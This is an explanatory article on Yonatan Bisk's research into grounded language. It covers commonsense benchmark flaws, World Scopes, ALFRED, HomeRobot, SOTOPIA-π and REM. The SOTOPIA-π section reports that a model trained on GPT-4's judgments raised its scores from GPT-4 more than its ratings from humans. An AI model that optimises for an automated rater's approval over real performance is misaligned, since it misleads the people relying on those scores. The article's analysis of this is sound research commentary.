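Newer models have surpassed those scores. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, answered about 92% of HellaSwag questions correctly. Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, scored 86.4% on PIQA.

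Scores for the strongest closed models on the original tests are hard to find. The nearest substitute is *Global PIQA* (2025), for which more than 350 researchers wrote new questions in the style of PIQA. It covers 141 language varieties and includes everyday knowledge in general. The closed systems tested include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of them average over 90% across languages. But scores vary widely between languages. On a set of questions translated into 131 varieties, the best result in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, was 33%, while guessing among the four answers gives 25%. The physical facts don't change with the language, so the models probably do badly in Ekpeye because they have seen so little of it.

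Chizhov and colleagues also looked for flaws in the questions themselves. They had a language model annotate all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set and checked a sample against human judgments. In 85% of the questions, at least one wrong answer was implausible whatever the context. One such answer recommended car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". About 8% of the questions had more than one acceptable answer.

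They then repeated the experiment that had exposed SWAG's weakness, removing the question. On average, 68% of the models' HellaSwag answers stayed the same. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy on four tests, including Winogrande, where the answers are single words and contain few clues themselves.

| Test | With question | Without question | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 25% |
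| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 50% |
| Global PIQA, English | 84.6% | 79.7% | 50% |
| Winogrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 50% |

HellaSwag has become a weaker test over time because GPT wrote its wrong endings. Adversarial filtering kept the ones that fooled BERT, but much of GPT's writing was poor by later standards, and models that could write better could also recognize its mistakes. Zellers and his co-authors had foreseen this when they wrote that the future of such tests depended on progress in language generation.

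A separate problem is that test items may have leaked into training data. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) lists HellaSwag and PIQA among the tests that overlap substantially with both training collections it examined. Many of HellaSwag's right answers also come from WikiHow, so a model trained on the web may have read them without seeing the test. Chizhov and his co-authors doubt that leaks explain the scores models get without seeing the questions, because removing the questions also left many of the models' wrong answers unchanged. But they could not rule out leaks for models whose training data is secret.

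New questions can be much harder. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) includes a new Chinese version of the test, with wrong answers that human annotators chose because they were confusing. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored only 68% on it. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the language, questions and prompts all differ from the English test.

### What the high scores measure

Models may have learned more about the physical world from text than Bisk and his co-authors expected, or written questions may never have tested physical understanding.

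There is good evidence that models learned more from text than expected. In 2019, Bisk and his colleagues blamed the gap between models and people on reporting bias, meaning what text leaves out. Models have since closed much of that gap without a body. Leaks of older test questions can't explain scores above 90% on Global PIQA, whose questions are new. The closed systems also accept images, so their scores don't show what text alone can teach. Still, reporting bias looks like a weaker barrier than it did in 2019. People may not warn each other against applying eyeshadow with a toothpick, but they publish a great deal of practical advice, and a model can combine what it reads.

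The scores without questions are ambiguous for PIQA, though they seem to favour the other reading. In one question, about making an outdoor pillow, the wrong solution is to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band. A reader can reject this without knowing the goal, but must know something about tin cans. BERT's success with scrambled endings on SWAG is much clearer evidence of a shortcut, since scrambling left little of the meaning.

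The stronger objection to PIQA is that it can't distinguish a model that reasons its way to an answer from one that has collected thousands of separate facts from how-to pages. *PROST* (2021), a later test of physical reasoning, points out that reasoning through PIQA would require an understanding of thousands of human experiences.

HellaSwag scores are therefore poor evidence of common sense. PIQA scores are better evidence, but only of physical knowledge expressed in words, which a model might be unable to act on. Bisk and his co-authors made this point in 2019, before any model had passed the test. But if every test is dismissed once a text-trained model passes it, the claim that text is not enough can never be proved wrong. A fair test of that claim has to specify in advance a task that a system trained on a lot of text could still fail. The blank blocks came closer to this than the later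 questions did, because the model had no answers to compare and its score depended on where the block ended up.

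## Embodiment and social interaction at Carnegie Mellon

In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Bisk and eleven co-authors, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argued that language research should move beyond text. They thought text-trained models lacked the experience of seeing, acting and dealing with other people, and Bisk's lab at Carnegie Mellon has since worked on these kinds of experience.

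### From use to experience

Bisk and colleagues claim that words get their meaning from how people use them to communicate, not from their statistical distribution, and that communication relies on many unwritten assumptions. They borrow an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which someone has written "BULL" on the side of a fence around a large field. A passer-by infers that the bull is dangerous and is on the other side of the fence, although neither is written there. Bisk and colleagues conclude that a learner's experience limits what words can mean to it, so a learner that has only text will miss part of language however much it reads.

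The conclusion follows only if we also assume that a learner can't work out the unwritten part from the written part. Text records people using language, and it carries traces of what they left out. How much a model can recover from those traces is an empirical question.

Bisk and colleagues sort learners into five World Scopes, or levels of experience. They illustrate the first four with Bisk's question about the orange, the baseball and the banana.

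| World Scope | What the learner has | What it can say about the orange |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | Small, curated collections of text | The words are nouns for things people can hold |
| 2. Internet | Text on the scale of the web | Oranges and baseballs both roll |
| 3. Perception | Images, sound and touch | Some of the objects give more than others, though it may misjudge the force needed |
| 4. Embodiment | Its own actions and their results | An orange handles like a baseball, but has a peel, gives and is edible like a banana |
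| 5. Social | Communication with other people | |

Bisk's doctoral systems belong to the first scope. In 2020, he and his co-authors placed most language research in the second. They also set a condition for entering each of the last three:

- **Perception:** the learner must be unable to succeed without perceiving something.
- **Embodiment:** it must be impossible to list all the learner's actions and their consequences.
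- **Social:** the learner must need a human's cooperation to reach its goals.

The condition for perception follows from the 2019 experiments in which Thomason, Gordon and Bisk found that models could answer visual questions without visual input. Failing any of the three conditions can rule a learner out of a scope, but meeting one doesn't prove that the learner belongs there.

### Two predictions from 2020

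Bisk and colleagues expected text-trained models to keep improving as they grew, but by less and less. They cited results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. Models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%. GPT-3, with 175 billion, gained another 8 points but still got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

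These figures are weak evidence of a slowdown. An elevenfold increase in model size added a few points and a further tenfold increase added eight, so the gain from multiplying size had not begun to shrink. Returns diminished only in that each extra point took more parameters.

They also predicted that a learner with endless hours of video would probably be unable to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it had never thrown either. This is much like a PIQA question, and some current models average over 90% on newer questions of that kind, though they have never thrown anything. Those results don't show whether models can answer the frisbee question, which a model could get right half the time by guessing. But they make it hard to argue that a learner must have thrown plates to answer it.

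Another of their examples, "Will this car fit through that tunnel?", is more convincing because the answer depends on a particular car and tunnel. But even if a system needs a camera to answer the question, it may not have needed one to learn what "fit" means.

### Replies to the success of text

One objection is that models have learned from text much of what Bisk and his co-authors thought required experience. They anticipated part of this objection in 2020. They accepted that models trained on web text had discovered rich syntax and semantics, but wrote that much of this research "targets a different goal than *language learning*". They also suggested that some knowledge needed to understand language may be impossible to put into words, citing studies in which children had trouble applying what they learned from books and tablets to the physical world.

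Their best reply is that people learn what words do by using them and seeing how others react. A toddler who tells someone "You're so lame!" learns the word's effect from the reaction. A fixed corpus contains other people's exchanges but can't show a learner the effects of its own words. This argument doesn't depend on how many facts a model can learn from text. It has lost some force since 2020, because developers now train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the chatbots' replies, which provide a limited form of the same feedback.

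In the 2021 essay that Hunter published, Bisk put the point more bluntly: "A child doesn't learn language from reading Wikipedia." That is true, but it doesn't follow that a machine has to learn the way children do.

A reader could add two defences not in the 2020 paper. One is that text records its writers' experience, so a model trained on text draws on that experience. This would keep experience as the source of meaning but give up the claim that the learner needs its own. The other is to treat the World Scopes as definitions, so that a text-trained model stays in the second scope whatever its test scores, but the scheme could then no longer be used to predict what such a model can do.

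### ALFRED and the robot butler

In the same essay, Bisk divided his lab's work into three questions: how systems trained on web images and text can build compatible representations of the world, how agents can learn to follow instructions in simplified simulations, and how to transfer what they learn to real robots. He assumed that a person would always be present as a user or teacher.

Bisk began working on household instructions in Seattle, before he joined the faculty. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), which he co-authored, presents 25,743 English directives for 8,055 demonstrations of household tasks in 120 simulated rooms. A planning program with full information about each room produced the demonstrations, which averaged 50 steps. Mechanical Turk workers watched them on video and wrote what they would tell a "smart robot". Each directive has a goal, such as rinsing a mug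 and putting it in the coffee maker, and step-by-step instructions.

The agent sees only what is in front of it. At each step it chooses one of 13 actions, and to handle an object it must mark the object's pixels in the image. Some mistakes can't be undone, so an agent told to put a clean apple in the refrigerator fails if it slices the only apple in the room.

In unfamiliar rooms, the baseline model completed 0.4% of the tasks and people completed 91%. Shridhar and colleagues also tested the model on single sub-goals, after moving it through the earlier part of the demonstration. Adjusted for wasted steps, its score was 89% for heating an object, because microwaves look much alike, and 22% for walking to the right place. A whole task has 7.5 sub-goals on average, so one weak skill is enough to make most attempts fail. Bisk discussed the poor results and possible remedies in *Grounded Language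 Understanding, with Yonatan Bisk*, an episode of the podcast *NLP Highlights*.

Success rates have since risen substantially. FILM, which Bisk wrote with So Yeon Min and others, has the agent build a map of the room with its objects labeled. The most recent system in the table is from *ESCAPE* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026). All three systems received the step-by-step instructions.

| | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
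|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| FILM | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| ESCAPE | 65.1% | 60.8% |
| People | not tested | 91.0% |

ESCAPE may not hold the record. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported in *EPO* that their system ranked first on the public leaderboard, and Qian and colleagues left that system out of their comparison.

Better language understanding probably explains little of the improvement from FILM to ESCAPE, because Qian and colleagues reused FILM's component for turning instructions into sub-tasks and worked on mapping and movement. When they removed the part that carries the map forward from one moment to the next, success in unfamiliar validation rooms fell from 61.3% to 27.2%. Removing the step-by-step instructions lowered the full system's test-set score by less than five points.

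Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn against this kind of misreading in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, a survey of 105 papers on language in embodied agents. A success rate measures the whole system, so researchers need a matched comparison to find out what the language contributed.

Planning is a bigger problem for systems that rely on a general language model and few or no training examples. In *AtomTree*, Zhai, Sha and Li (2026) analysed the failures of one such system, FLARE. Bad plans caused 39% of failures on tasks whose reference plan had up to seven steps, and 69% on tasks with longer plans. Zhai, Sha and Li also put the best success rate on ALFRED below 50%, which is too low if ESCAPE is included.

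ALFRED doesn't meet the 2020 condition for embodiment because it has only 13 actions, which researchers can list. Bisk and his co-authors acknowledged that this is possible even in complex simulations.

### HomeRobot in a real apartment

HomeRobot, the project with Meta, used continuous movement and a physical robot. Every instruction was to move an object from one piece of furniture to another, and the robot had never seen the home or the particular object before. Yenamandra and colleagues used the Stretch, a one-armed mobile robot that cost about $25,000, and built a matching simulation with 2,535 objects in 60 furnished homes.

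They compared hand-written rules with skills learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In a real three-room apartment, the rules succeeded in three of 20 trials and the learned skills in four. In simulation, the best version completed 14.8% of tasks when the simulator supplied perfect object labels. No version got above 0.6% with an ordinary object detector, which often failed to recognise the object the robot had been told to move.

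A 2023 competition attracted 61 teams. Yenamandra and colleagues report that the best success rate in simulation was 10.8%, compared with 0.8% for their own rule-based program. The original programs tried each skill once and moved on, while the best teams added ways to detect failures and recover from them.

The top three teams then had three trials each in a real apartment. The winner succeeded once, while the organisers' own learned baseline, which had completed no tasks in simulation, succeeded twice. The organisers took the winner's success as a sign that simulation had predicted real performance, but the baseline's result counts against this, and three trials are too few to show it. *MoTo* (2025) later raised that baseline's success on the simulated validation set by about 3.5 points, by choosing where the robot should stand before it handles an object.

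HomeRobot comes closer than ALFRED to the fourth World Scope, but it tests less language. Yenamandra and colleagues deferred more natural and complex instructions to later work.

### Learning from conversation

Bisk and his colleagues addressed the fifth scope through role play. In *SOTOPIA* (2023), an environment developed at Carnegie Mellon, agents play characters who each have a private goal. For example, Sam wants to persuade Mia to join a trip she has declined. Characters can speak, gesture, take a physical action or leave.

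Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, used this environment to train Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

1. GPT-4 wrote 100 new situations for each round of training, involving negotiation, collaboration or competition.
2. Two agents acted out each situation ten times with different characters. In one method, called behaviour cloning, GPT-4 played both parts. In the other, self-reinforcement, the model in training played both.
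3. GPT-4 rated how far each character had achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept the conversations with high ratings.
4. They trained the model to produce the successful character's turns.

Behaviour cloning followed by self-reinforcement worked best. The table shows goal ratings on the 14 hardest test situations, where GPT-3.5 played the other character.

| Who gave the rating | Trained 7B model | GPT-4 |
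|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.71 | 5.89 |
| People | 4.29 | 5.25 |

GPT-4's ratings suggested that the small model had almost caught up, but human ratings still showed a gap of nearly a full point. GPT-4 had also chosen the training conversations, so the model had learned to produce what GPT-4 rated highly, whether or not people agreed. Wang and colleagues found that the difference between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings grew as training went on. Training still improved the model, since people rated it about two points higher than the original on believability.

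SOTOPIA-π doesn't meet the 2020 condition for social learning because no person took part in the training conversations. The inflated ratings are a practical argument for that condition, since a model trained on another model's judgments can improve its ratings more than its ability to interact with people.

### REM and keeping track of objects

The newest of the four works, *REM* (Thompson, Garcia-Lopez and Bisk, 2025), tested whether models that accept images can keep track of a scene as the viewpoint changes. Each model received between two and 64 pictures from a camera moving among coloured cones, spheres and cuboids, along with every camera movement, such as "15° Right". In the main test's 47,019 questions, the model had to count objects, compare their numbers, or say which of two objects was on the left or had appeared first.

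OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that newer ones have since replaced, answered 80.0% of the questions correctly. On a subset of 154 questions, people scored 97.8% and o3 scored 80.1%. On the full set, o3 got 92.3% of the left-or-right questions right, but only 35.7% of the counting questions whose answer was two or more.

In a separate test, the camera turned through a full circle. Halfway around, the scene looked much as it had at the start, but most of the objects were different and one or two were duplicates of earlier ones. When the correct count was two, o3 gave too low a number in 86% of cases with one duplicated object and 90% with two. It was given the camera's movements but still treated two objects as one.

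Thompson and colleagues attribute this to the models' lack of a stable internal map, despite their extensive training on video. But o3 also undercounted in single pictures, by about a third on average, so some of the counting errors have a simpler cause. The rotation test is better evidence for their explanation. In that test, o3 was right more than 90% of the time when the correct count was one, so it could usually recognise the object it was counting.

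REM is also Bisk's most recent answer to the objection from text, and his homepage lists no later paper. It supports only part of his case, because it shows something the models couldn't do but doesn't compare them with a learner that had moved around for itself. ESCAPE got much of its advantage on ALFRED from a map that its designers built in, so the missing ability might come from a better design without richer experience. Thompson and colleagues themselves call for new architectures as well as new training methods.

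### What Bisk has said in public

The 2021 essay is Bisk's fullest statement for a general audience. "Language learning requires physically existing in the world", he wrote, and he named robot butlers as the long-term goal, which he did not expect to reach "anytime soon". He acknowledged that the choice of simulator limits which words an agent can learn. If an agent can roll objects around in a simulator, it can learn about their shape, size and mass, but perhaps not how they deform when squeezed. He considered research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and want, even less mature than the rest.

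Bisk took a different tone in the abstract for *Language*, a CMU Robotics Institute talk he gave on 15 March 2024. He wrote that language is now the basis of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and that by implication it "will replace the entire robotics control stack" as the most important thing to work on. Taken literally, this contradicts most of what he has published since 2020. He was probably making fun of the enthusiasm for language models, since the talk's title is a question about why robots can't use language. He does not discuss AI risk or governance in the essay or the abstract.
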